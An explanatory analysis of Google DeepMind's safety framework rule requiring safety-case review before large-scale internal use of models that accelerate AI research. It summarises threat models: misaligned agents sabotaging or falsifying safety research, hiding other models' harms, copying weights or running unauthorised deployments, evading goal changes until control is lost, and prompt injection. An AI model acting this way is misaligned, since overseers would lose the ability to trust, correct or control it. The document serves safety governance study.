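# Google DeepMind's Safety Case Review for Large-Scale Internal Deployment

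## The framework and the rule added in September 2025

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory and the developer of the Gemini models, publishes the Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for severe risks from its most capable models. The framework lists the dangerous capabilities staff look for in a new model, describes how they test for them, and sets conditions that a model with such capabilities must meet before people may use it.

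On September 22, 2025, Google DeepMind added a condition on the use of models inside the company to its existing conditions on public release. The new condition applies to models that substantially speed up AI research or could take it over from human researchers. Such a model could go into large-scale use among Google's employees only after a body inside Google had reviewed a safety case and found it adequate. A safety case is an assessable argument, backed by evidence, that the severe risks tied to a model's capabilities have fallen to an appropriate level.

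### Four versions in two years

Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented version 1.0 of the framework on May 17, 2024, in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. They called it exploratory, said the risks were beyond the reach of models at the time, and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. They planned to identify which capabilities could lead to severe harm, test models often enough to have warning before one acquired them, and apply a mitigation plan once a test gave that warning. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, Google DeepMind was the third frontier AI company (a developer of the most capable models) to adopt such a framework.

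Version 2.0 followed on February 4, 2025, version 3.0 on September 22, 2025, and version 3.1 on April 17, 2026. Google DeepMind writes the framework itself and reserves the right to change its approach as it learns more. Version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) also warned that the company's adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google DeepMind removed that condition in version 3.0 but kept the view that its measures protect society only if all relevant developers provide similar protection.

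### Critical capability levels and the kinds of risk

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is built around critical capability levels (CCLs), the levels of capability at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". To set a CCL, Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines the level as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need for one of those paths. For cyber attacks, a model reaches the CCL when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale".

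A CCL describes what a model could do without its protections. When a model reaches one, Google must show that the protections are good enough, but reaching it does not by itself mean that the model will do harm. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind described its CCLs as deliberately conservative and acknowledged that "it is not clear to what extent CCLs might translate to harm" in the real world. If a model reaches no CCL, the framework treats its severe risks as acceptable for both further development and deployment. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below the CCLs so that its staff can prepare a response before a model reaches one.

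Version 3.0 sorts the risks into three kinds:

- **Misuse** is the risk that a person uses a model to do harm. It has CCLs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for cyber attacks, and for harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.
- **Machine learning research and development (ML R&D)** covers models that can do AI research or accelerate it. The worry here is that such capabilities may "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks", and so make other routes to severe harm more likely. There are two CCLs, one for substantially accelerating AI progress and one for fully automating the work of a research team.
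- **Misalignment** is the risk that a model acts against its operators' intentions and becomes difficult to control. Google DeepMind labelled this part of version 3.0 exploratory and illustrative, and attached no criteria to it for deciding when a risk is acceptable.

The September 2025 rule applies only to the ML R&D CCLs. Google DeepMind has reclassified this domain more than any other. Version 1.0 listed it beside autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Version 2.0 placed it under misuse, citing the danger that someone would use a research-capable model to obtain or spread other powerful models. Version 3.0 gave it its own section and added misalignment to the dangers to assess. Version 3.1 merged it with the misalignment domain, presumably because the two have similar threat models and call for similar safeguards, as the *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* review suggests.

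### Security mitigations and deployment mitigations

Google DeepMind divides its safeguards into two categories, and the new rule belongs to only one of them.

Security mitigations protect a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who steals the weights may be able to remove the safeguards and use the model's full capabilities. Version 3.0 grades this protection using security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. Google DeepMind recommends level 2 for the misuse CCLs, level 3 for a model that accelerates AI research and level 4 for one that automates it. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Google may use a lower level if, for example, its security matches what other developers apply to models of similar capability.

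Deployment mitigations are safeguards on a model in use. Those against misuse include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring accounts, verifying users and fixing weaknesses that let people bypass the model's restrictions through prompts. The list for ML R&D overlaps with this one but emphasizes measures that guard against the model as well as its users: limiting what the model can access, monitoring its activity and escalating problems, auditing, and alignment training, which aims to make the model behave as its developers intend.

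The safety case depends on the deployment mitigations. Security has a separate test, which a model at a CCL must meet even during development. This makes sense because someone could steal a model before it is deployed.

### What internal deployment means

Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI model within its own company. For example, Google engineers might have an unreleased Gemini model write and debug the code that will train its successor. Customers cannot use the model, but it works on real systems with whatever access the engineers have given it.

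Version 3.0 used the term "internal deployments" without defining it. The glossary in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines them as "model releases restricted to Google employees for internal use". External deployments are releases to anyone outside Google, from a private trial with a few chosen organisations to a public launch. The deployment review does not cover further development, which is the continued training and building of a model.

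Under version 3.0, the engineers in the example would have needed an approved safety case if their model had reached an ML R&D CCL and their use of it was "large scale", a term that version 3.0 also left undefined.

### The old text and the new

Before September 2025, version 2.0 already required a safety case for every model at a misuse CCL, which at that time included the ML R&D levels. Google DeepMind had adapted the procedure from one of the graded deployment levels in version 1.0 and extended it to all such models. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) justified the extension on the grounds that "all critical capabilities warrant this thorough mitigation process". Staff were to develop the safeguards and the safety case together, and "general availability deployment" could go ahead only if a corporate governance body reviewed and approved the case.

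A footnote in version 2.0 defines general availability narrowly, as "public deployments intended for production use" without significant restrictions on who may use the model or for what. The requirement therefore did not cover limited trials with outside testers or any use by Google's own staff.

Did version 2.0 deal with internal use anywhere else? Not expressly. The word "internal" occurs in it only once, in a remark about consulting internal and external experts. A few passages come close:

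- For models able to reason their way around human control, Google DeepMind proposed automated monitoring in "high-stakes deployments", and did not specify whether these were inside or outside the company. In version 3.0 the phrase became "high-stakes internal deployments", in the section that the company called illustrative only.
- Looking ahead, Google DeepMind wrote that AI developers should prepare safety cases for models that might deliberately undermine human control, to show that deployment would be safe even if a model were trying to do so. This was a statement of where the approach might go, with no review procedure attached.
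- If a model's risks outran the available safeguards, the response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Such a pause could have reached internal use too, but it was only an option. Version 3.0 does not repeat the sentence.

Google DeepMind states the new rule in section 3.1.2 of version 3.0, on deployment mitigations for ML R&D. It says that "external deployments and large scale internal deployments" may go ahead only once the responsible governance function has found the safety case adequate for each CCL that the model has reached. The company also announces an "added focus on large scale internal deployments" at the start of the section, and says at the end that it believes the process lets it judge the risk before a model is "released or deployed internally at scale".

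In Section 3.1, Google DeepMind introduced the change more generally, explaining that deployment mitigations for ML R&D address different threats from misuse mitigations and "therefore also include measures for large scale internal deployments".

The remaining passage is in section 1.6, which summarizes the criteria for accepting risk. For a model at an ML R&D CCL, one criterion is that deployment mitigations have brought the risk of severe harm to an appropriate level. Google DeepMind requires this "only for external deployment and large scale internal deployment", and does not require it for further development. The corresponding paragraph on misuse mentions only external deployment. Section 1.6 introduces its criteria with "if, for example", so they read as examples of when a risk is acceptable. The rule therefore depends on section 3.1.2, which has no such qualifier.

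The table compares the wording of the two versions, then their effect on a model that has reached an ML R&D CCL.

| | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments that must wait for review | "general availability deployment" | "external deployments and large scale internal deployments" |
| Who decides | "the appropriate corporate governance body" | "the appropriate governance function" |
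| Where ML R&D risk belongs | Under misuse | In a section of its own |
| Unrestricted public release | Review required | Review required |
| Trial with selected outside testers | No review required | Review required |
| Large-scale use by Google employees | No review required | Review required |
| Smaller-scale use by Google employees | No review required | No review required |
| Further development | No review required | No review required |

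As the table shows, version 3.0 extended the review to restricted external releases and large-scale internal use. The accompanying announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, drew attention only to the internal change. In it, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) described safety case reviews before external launches as the company's existing practice. They wrote that large-scale internal deployments can also pose risk at the ML R&D levels, "so we are now expanding this approach to include such deployments". Section 3.1.2 applies to a model that has reached either of the two ML R&D thresholds, although the announcement's reference to "advanced" ML R&D CCLs could suggest that only the higher one counts.

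### The current version

In the current version of the framework, version 3.1 of April 2026, Google DeepMind replaced "large scale internal deployments" with "high-risk internal deployments", which it defines by what employees use the model for.

Version 3.1 appears to be the latest version of the framework. It is the last edition listed on Google DeepMind's website, and it was still the newest one there in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the following month, has separate headings for CCL assessments and for assessments against tracked capability levels, the lower thresholds that version 3.1 introduced for significant but not severe harm.

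## Why Google DeepMind extended review to internal use

Google DeepMind explained the September 2025 rule briefly in its announcement. Flynn and colleagues wrote that models at the ML R&D levels bring risks of misalignment as well as misuse. They named two sources of misalignment risk: such a model might take "undirected action", and developers would probably build it into how they make and deploy AI. This is the background to their remark that large-scale internal deployments "can also pose risk".

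Undirected action is action that nobody asked the model to take. Its consequences depend on where the model works. A chatbot that takes such an action in one conversation usually does little damage, but a model that writes training code, runs experiments and tests other models can affect everything the company builds afterwards. This can happen before the public has access to the model.

In a footnote to version 3.0, Google DeepMind gives a related reason for treating ML R&D separately from misuse. The two categories differ in "which deployment could lead to severe harm". Someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon is most likely outside the company, so the danger begins mainly at release. The developer is a heavy user of models for AI research, so the danger there can begin with internal use.

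Section 3.2.1 of version 3.0 gives a fuller argument in one sentence, with three premises. Models that can accelerate AI progress may be better able to undermine human control, they may give developers an incentive for "greater (and therefore higher risk) deployment", and outsiders who misuse them could obtain or spread other powerful models. Google DeepMind does not say which premises call for a check before internal use and which call for one only before release.

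### Undermining human control

Google DeepMind does not explain why skill at AI research would indicate an ability to escape control, but the two probably draw on the same knowledge. A model that can improve how a company trains and tests AI systems can also identify how that training and testing could fail. It needs access to the systems involved to do this work.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes what could go wrong at a company where AI agents do most of the research. The paper's test for this stage is whether giving up the agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. At that stage, a misaligned agent could falsify the results of a safety experiment or insert bugs that delay it. An agent assigned to evaluate other models could fail to report their harmful behaviour. It might also use the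 company's computing power to set up an unauthorised deployment.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a hypothetical example of such a failure. A company gives an AI system the broad task of improving AI research. The system cuts training costs to a third, so its developers give it more resources and independence. It then runs into ethics reviews, legal questions and attempts to change its goal. Each time it works around an obstacle, its success reinforces the behaviour. Eventually the system has access to so much of the company's infrastructure that staff struggle to take back control. The scenario assumes that nobody has solved misalignment and that the company's monitoring is poor.

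Google has already begun the integration that Flynn and colleagues called likely. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), published after the rule, Google DeepMind uses Gemini models to write, review and maintain code for its developer tools, including safety-critical systems such as monitoring software, access controls and the programs that test whether models are safe. Google also uses Gemini to build and maintain the cloud infrastructure on which its models run. The review calls the central risk "circularity", meaning that a misaligned model could weaken the defences intended to contain its successors.

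Sabotage of research would be especially hard to catch. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for handling severe risks from highly capable AI. The plan includes bootstrapping, in which each generation of aligned models helps align the next. Monitoring and restricted access may stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm directly, but they cannot make it do its best at alignment research. People may also have trouble verifying the research because it would be new.

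This premise supports a check before internal use more clearly than the other two do. If Google checked models only at release, a misaligned model might already have spent months working on the company's code and safety research.

The argument is weakest where it infers a model's behaviour from its ability. A model can be an excellent researcher and have no tendency to deceive anyone. Version 3.0 has separate levels, called instrumental reasoning levels, for the stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) that a model would need to evade oversight. A research threshold could therefore trigger a review of a harmless model and miss a stealthy one that is mediocre at research.

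The unnecessary review would take relatively little work. Google could argue in the safety case that the model is unable to cause severe harm even if it tries, an argument that Shah and colleagues considered suitable for models from early 2025. Missing the stealthy model would be more serious, because Google DeepMind attached no review to the instrumental reasoning levels in version 3.0. There is also some evidence of bad behaviour. Stix and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which models schemed, meaning that they covertly pursued goals their developers did not intend, but describe the scheming as "incompetent".

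### The temptation to deploy more widely

A developer has more to gain from using an AI that is good at research than one that is weak at it. The developer therefore has reason to run more copies, give them more access and spend less time checking their work.

Stix and colleagues argue that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable staff, and that a company that could automate their work might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Income from selling access to its models could look small by comparison. Giving the models wider permissions would make them more useful but harder to oversee, and they may come to write code faster than people can review it. Stix and colleagues note that Google was already using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code in 2024, though engineers still normally approved it.

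Shah and colleagues also argue that larger deployments of an AI system are riskier because people find it harder to oversee the system's actions.

Google DeepMind's wording covers deployment in general, but developers feel commercial pressure to release any good model, whatever its strengths. A research-capable model is different because its developer can profit by keeping it in-house. The premise therefore supports a check on internal use and helps explain why Google DeepMind chose large-scale use in particular.

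Greater deployment may not always be riskier. Shah and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to do "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety", because human researchers will not keep up with AI progress on their own. If so, delaying a model's internal use could also delay the research that makes later models safe.

Five months before the rule, Google DeepMind published a proposal to develop safety cases that "guide our deployment of internal AI capability" for speeding up safety research. The proposal is a close precursor of the rule, but it covered only one use of internal models and included no capability threshold or approval procedure.

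The size of a deployment is also a crude measure of its danger. A few agents that can change training code may pose more risk than thousands of employees using a model to summarise documents. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), published two months after the rule, recommends looking at where a system works, its tools and its permissions. It counts AI research and development among the high-stakes settings, alongside military uses and critical infrastructure.

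### Help for outside attackers

Outsiders can misuse a model only if they can reach it, mainly by using it after release or stealing its weights. The framework addresses theft through security mitigations, which do not depend on whether employees are using the model. The risk of misuse by outsiders is therefore mainly a reason to review a model before release. Such misuse was also Google DeepMind's main concern in version 2.0 of the framework, which treated ML R&D as a form of misuse. This may be why the company did not require a review of internal use at that time.

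Internal use does give attackers some openings. Shah and colleagues warn of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system will read. An internal agent that browses the web could read such instructions even though no outsider has an account. Stix and colleagues mention intruders who break into a company's infrastructure and run hidden jobs there. Both threats are reasons to protect internal deployments, though good security might deal with them without a safety case.

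It is also unclear how much an outsider would gain from stealing a model's weights. Google DeepMind expects research acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows" more than from a model alone, and a thief would have the weights but not Google's tools, staff and data centres. This argument is much weaker for a model that can fully automate a research team. Google DeepMind warns that anyone with such a model and enough computing power could quickly reach much more powerful capabilities.

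### Acceleration inside the company

Besides the three premises, Flynn and colleagues mentioned a broader danger, that models might accelerate AI research "to potentially destabilizing levels". A model could do this without misbehaving or leaving the company.

Shah and colleagues examine the possibility with a simple growth model. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing hardware, *c*. The rate of improvement is then

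dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1.

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much additional research effort helps, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If λ/β is greater than 1, progress keeps speeding up even without more hardware, and if it is below 1, the growth rate falls over time.

The evidence does not settle which case applies. In the estimates that Shah and colleagues cite, the ratio is 0.83 for computer chess, the field with the best data, with a standard error of 0.15. The median estimates for computer vision and three other fields are above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model is also too optimistic about growth because it leaves out the computing power that experiments require, and too pessimistic because it assumes that hardware never increases. Shah and colleagues concluded only that runaway acceleration is plausible enough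 to plan for.

Stix and colleagues give a more modest example. They start from an estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms triples each year, then suppose, for illustration, that an internal AI system raises the yearly gain to ninefold. The company would then make a year's progress at the earlier rate in six months, since 9^0.5 = 3. They worry that the company would have a reason to replace each model as soon as a better one was ready, leaving less time to test the replacement.

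A check before release would come late for this danger too. Shah and colleagues expect "a period of elevated risk" as people delegate more research to AI, because they will have to make important decisions quickly. Outsiders might not notice, because progress through software alone would not require the large hardware purchases that usually reveal a company's plans, as Stix and colleagues point out. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) similarly argues that the public can see problems in a released system and press the company to fix them, but internal use attracts no such scrutiny.

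But a safety case offers only limited protection against research moving too fast. Even if Google shows that each model is well controlled, its research programme as a whole could move faster than governments or its own safety staff can follow.

### Earlier calls for checks on internal use

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) appeared on January 17, eight months before the rule. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, listed Google DeepMind's framework among the policies that focused on testing before public release. It argued that such testing suits products such as cars, which mainly endanger the customer, but that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while still inside the company.

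METR described three such dangers. Attackers could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue its own goals during internal use. A model pursuing its own goals might sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it. METR wrote that, at a minimum, companies "should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal usage". It also asked for better internal monitoring, more disclosure and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It still considered testing before release probably necessary, but not sufficient.

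Even if a company watches a model closely while employees use it, switching the model off when something goes wrong may not undo the harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists, among the events that could start a loss of control, a model that has copied itself to infrastructure outside Google's reach. Code that a model had altered would also remain in place after the shutdown. These possibilities weaken an argument that a defender of the older approach could draw from METR, which conceded that a company can end the risks of internal use by ending the use, whereas it remains exposed to theft for as long as it holds the weights.

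Stix and colleagues argued in April 2025 that a model might be more dangerous inside a company than after release. Developers can run it before they add safeguards, or use a version trained never to refuse a request. They may give it access to computing clusters, unpublished research and the code for its successor. They also have less reason to worry about their reputation when no customer is involved. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that much of this was speculative, since companies publish little about how they use their models internally.

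In their other main scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers keep an advanced system to themselves and use it to gain economic or political power, possibly even to stage a coup. Google DeepMind's argument in section 3.2.1 does not cover this, and the only misuse it mentions is by external threat actors.

Stix and colleagues recommended that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal deployment and test models for scheming before employees use them. They also called for a dedicated board to oversee internal deployment, rules on which employees may use a model, and reports to government agencies. The September 2025 rule most closely resembles the first recommendation, although Google DeepMind required a safety case instead of a specific test for scheming.

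### What the record supports about the motive

Flynn and colleagues did not explain why Google DeepMind came to this view between February 2025, when it published version 2.0 without the rule, and September. METR may have influenced the change, since it had asked for tests before "widespread" internal use and Google DeepMind then introduced a review before "large scale" internal use. Legal developments such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 may also have contributed. But the similar wording and the timing do not establish a cause, and researchers inside and outside the company could have reached the same conclusion independently.

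Flynn and colleagues attributed the September update as a whole to work with experts in industry, academia and government, lessons from earlier versions and "evolving best practices". They did not connect any of these to the rule on internal use. Version 3.0 links to a METR page, but only as part of the general discussion of safety frameworks.

The link to the paper by Shah and colleagues is firmer. Two of the announcement's three authors, Flynn and Dragan, also co-wrote that paper. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind cites the paper's section 5, on misuse, beside its list of misuse safeguards, and section 6, on misalignment, beside its list of ML R&D safeguards. In section 6, Shah and colleagues recommend treating an AI system much like an employee who might be untrustworthy, by giving it its own identity and only the access it needs, logging what it does and watching for unusual behaviour.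 The citation identifies a source for the safeguards, but it does not show that the paper prompted the decision to review internal use.

Google DeepMind said it extended review to internal use because models at these levels may act without direction and because it expects to build them into its own AI development. This is the only documented motive, and any influence from METR, Apollo Research or lawmakers is an inference.

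## When a model counts as having reached the trigger

A model needs an approved safety case before large-scale internal use only if it has reached one of the two ML R&D CCLs. Google DeepMind defined both in version 3.0 of the framework and kept the definitions unchanged in version 3.1:

- **ML R&D acceleration level 1:** the model "has been used to accelerate AI development", with the result that AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".
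- **ML R&D automation level 1:** the model "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs".

### Acceleration level 1

Google DeepMind defines acceleration level 1 by what a model "has been used" to do, unlike the other CCLs in version 3.0, which depend on what a model can do or provide.

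Version 2.0 used the phrase "can or has been used", so it covered a model that was able to speed up AI development even if nobody had yet used it for that. Google DeepMind deleted "can or" in version 3.0 and gave no reason in that document. It may have thought the ability was too hard to judge in advance, since a test of the model alone would leave out the tools and workflows around it.

The new wording fits poorly with the general definition of a CCL as a minimal set of capabilities, because a model is equally capable before and after the company notices faster progress. Google could therefore treat past use as evidence of a capability, and count an equally capable model that nobody has used yet as having reached the CCL. This reading is more sensible, but the literal text does not require it.

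In version 3.0, Google DeepMind also removed the multiple and the baseline years from its description of substantial acceleration, which in version 2.0 was "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". This could make the level easier to reach if Google now treats a rise of 50% as substantial, or harder if it compares current progress with a recent period in which AI was already helping, so that the increase looks small.

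The definition also leaves unclear whose progress counts. It refers to AI progress in general, but Google DeepMind says it may judge the level partly by its own success in speeding up research. One company's research could double in speed while the field moves only slightly faster. The company's own speed is the more useful measure for a rule about internal use.

Finally, the use of the model must have caused the acceleration. Google might have bought more chips or hired more researchers in the same period. Its staff might also have used several models at once, and Google DeepMind does not explain how to measure each model's contribution. On a strict reading, five models that together doubled the pace of research could each fall short of the level.

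Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a more specific threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects such progress. The word "expects" has much the same effect as the "can" that Google DeepMind deleted.

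### Automation level 1

Google DeepMind kept the word "can" in the second definition, so testers could in principle find that a model had reached this level before anyone deployed it.

The phrase "any team" could mean at least one team or every team. The second reading is more natural, just as a player who can beat anyone in the club can beat everyone in it. It is also much more demanding, because a model that could replace the team that prepares training data but not the team that designs new architectures would not qualify. Version 2.0 set the level at full automation of "the AI R&D pipeline". The second reading stays close to that standard, while the first lowers it to replacing a single team.

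The word "fully" makes the trigger even harder to reach. A model that did 95% of every team's work would not reach it if people still had to do the rest, even if they no longer understood most of what the model was doing. The definition also leaves out safety teams, since their purpose is not to improve capabilities.

Because the level includes a condition on cost, a model can reach it without any new training if it becomes cheaper to run. For example, a model that can do a team's work at three times the team's cost would reach the level if its cost fell by two-thirds. A company that looked only for new capabilities would miss this change. Google DeepMind does not list what the "all-inclusive" cost covers, but it presumably includes computing power and human supervision.

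### The circularity problem

The September 2025 rule requires Google to review a model's safety case before large-scale internal use. But a model reaches acceleration level 1 only after its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, which would normally take large-scale use. Google could therefore have been using the model at large scale for months before the rule requires a review.

Exceptions to this are possible in theory. A few researchers running a great many agents might speed up the whole company's work, or outside customers might produce the acceleration after a public release. Version 3.1 largely removes the first exception. Google DeepMind's examples of high-risk use include automating ML R&D, so the work that would bring a model to the level may itself require prior review.

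Suppose, using invented numbers, that Google tracks its AI progress on an internal index that has been rising by 10 points a year, and that it regards a doubling as substantial. In January it gives a new model to 40 researchers as a trial, and in April it opens the model to 3,000.

| Period (all figures invented) | Researchers using the model | Progress at a yearly rate | Multiple of the old rate |
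|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 40 | 10.5 points | 1.05 |
| April to June | 3,000 | 14 points | 1.4 |
| July to September | 3,000 | 21 points | 2.1 |

The model reaches acceleration level 1 by the end of September. It needed no safety case in April because it was below that level. Google would now have to decide whether to suspend a model that 3,000 people use every day. Google DeepMind wrote in version 3.0 that large-scale internal deployments "take place only after" approval, which could mean that they must not begin without approval or that they must not continue without it. The post-deployment provisions in that version deal with updating a safety case, which this model does not have.

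Even the finding for September depends on how staff do the analysis. If they attribute 5 of the 11 additional points to new chips, the model accounts for a rise from 10 to 16, a multiple of 1.6. If they compare the last quarter with the one before it, the multiple is 1.5. Either way, they could conclude that the model is below the level.

Google has several possible answers to the circularity problem.

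**Alert thresholds.** Google could act as soon as a model crosses the alert threshold. If the threshold were 1.3 times the old rate, the model in the example would cross it in the April to June quarter, after wide use has begun but before the model reaches the CCL. An alert based on test results would be more useful because it could come before April.

The text gives some support for acting on such a warning. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind said it would determine whether a model "has met or will meet a CCL" and then whether it needed more safeguards. But it required a safety case review only for levels that a model "has reached", and version 3.1 omits "will meet". After an alert, Google DeepMind must therefore examine the model and make a plan, but it does not have to approve a safety case.

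A company may also fail to notice that its models have crossed its own warning threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

After an alert, Google DeepMind draws up a response plan, which usually involves applying safeguards. The plan could require a full safety case and limit internal use until someone approves that case. This would solve the problem, but Google DeepMind is free to choose something weaker. In version 3.1, it says these plans are meant to prepare for "future models reaching a CCL", so a plan might not change the current model's deployment. If the model is still far from the CCL and the risks remain acceptable, the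 plan may only move the alert threshold.

The circularity does not affect the automation level, since a model can reach it without having been in use. But models will probably accelerate research substantially well before one of them can replace any team at Google, and the automation level offers no protection during that period. METR (2026) similarly criticised the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

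Google could accept a late review for the first model and review the next one on time. The literal wording is a problem here too, because a new model has not yet "been used" for anything. Version 3.1 treats different model versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, so an updated version would inherit its predecessor's status, but a model from a new training run would not. Google would have to infer that such a model is at the level because it is at least as capable as the old one.

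That inference is reasonable, and it would limit the gap to one generation of models. But missing that generation would be serious, because the first model to speed up AI research substantially would probably also write much of its successor's code.

Google could avoid the problem by treating a promising model as if it had already reached the level. It has a comparable procedure for low-risk external deployments, such as a trial with a few trusted testers. Under version 3.1, staff may skip the capability assessment for such a trial if the governance function finds the risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached a CCL. Google DeepMind did not extend this procedure to internal use.

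The circularity is therefore a fault in the wording that Google can work around if it chooses to. Restoring "can" would remove most of the circularity but would require a forecast.

### How Google DeepMind assesses the levels

The main tests are early warning evaluations, which measure a model's dangerous capabilities and how close it is to a level. Staff try to give the model suitable scaffolding, software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks, so that the results also apply to the systems people will build with it. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a separate section on this work.

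For the ML R&D levels, Google DeepMind may also consider how much its own research has sped up. It reasons that tests for misuse have to be conservative because criminals or hostile states may work harder than Google's testers to get dangerous help out of a model. But it does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into ML R&D than Google does, so Google's researchers should be among the first to notice if a model could greatly accelerate AI research.

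This is sensible for a level that depends on actual use, and no benchmark can directly show that a whole company is moving faster. But the evidence arrives late, is hard to interpret, and isn't visible to outsiders.

The simplest approach is to ask the researchers. Anthropic surveyed its staff for its February 2026 report, and METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one.

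An experiment will underestimate the effect of AI if participants hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. In an update on its study of software developers, METR (2026) quoted a participant who avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, because the study might forbid using AI on them.

Even an accurate figure for researchers would not give the rate of AI progress. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, explains why with a simple model. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training, and AI assistance speeds up only the algorithms. To double overall progress, a company would have to improve its algorithms perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. That improvement in turn depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

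speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in labour).

To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times for the speed-up in algorithmic progress, which requires a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. Cotra suggests that the labour speed-up needed may now be about 10 times, because good ideas become harder to find as research moves faster.

Even if Google's researchers actually worked three times as fast, algorithms would improve about 1.7 times as fast, and overall progress would be only 40 to 50% faster. A survey could therefore show a dramatic change in people's work while the company's overall pace of progress remained well short of doubling.

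Measuring progress directly is not much easier, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when they included other developers' models. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

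METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". If Google still used a doubling as its standard, a careful analyst with figures like these could place a model on either side of acceleration level 1.

Outsiders would have even less evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone who looked only at public models could make a case that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one sudden jump. Results from Anthropic's internal models undermined that case. Released Gemini models might give a similarly incomplete picture of Google's progress.

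The choice of measure and the cause of a change also matter. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. A new type of model can speed up progress even if AI has done none of the research, and that speedup would not meet Google DeepMind's definition.

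Tests of individual models could compensate for some of these weaknesses. But the capabilities most relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure", according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update on publicly available models.

### When the assessment takes place

Google DeepMind extended the review to internal use but still schedules its main assessment around external deployment. In version 3.0, it committed to a risk assessment for a new model's first external deployment. In version 3.1, it says it conducts a critical capability assessment, its full check against the capability levels, before that deployment. Neither version sets a date for an assessment before the first internal deployment.

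Employees could therefore use a model for months before its scheduled assessment. If Google never released the model outside the company, that assessment might never come due. This matters most for a model that Google values mainly for the research it can do.

In both versions, Google DeepMind also says more broadly that it manages risk throughout development, before and after deployment, and that its approach lets it monitor a model's capabilities "throughout the entire lifecycle". Version 3.0 mentions general capability tests after a training run, which help staff decide whether they need a full risk assessment. Version 3.1 describes a regular check after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour and skills. Staff compare the new version of the model with the last one that was fully assessed, which should help keep small improvements from adding up unnoticed.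 They may also run a lighter form of the early warning evaluations.

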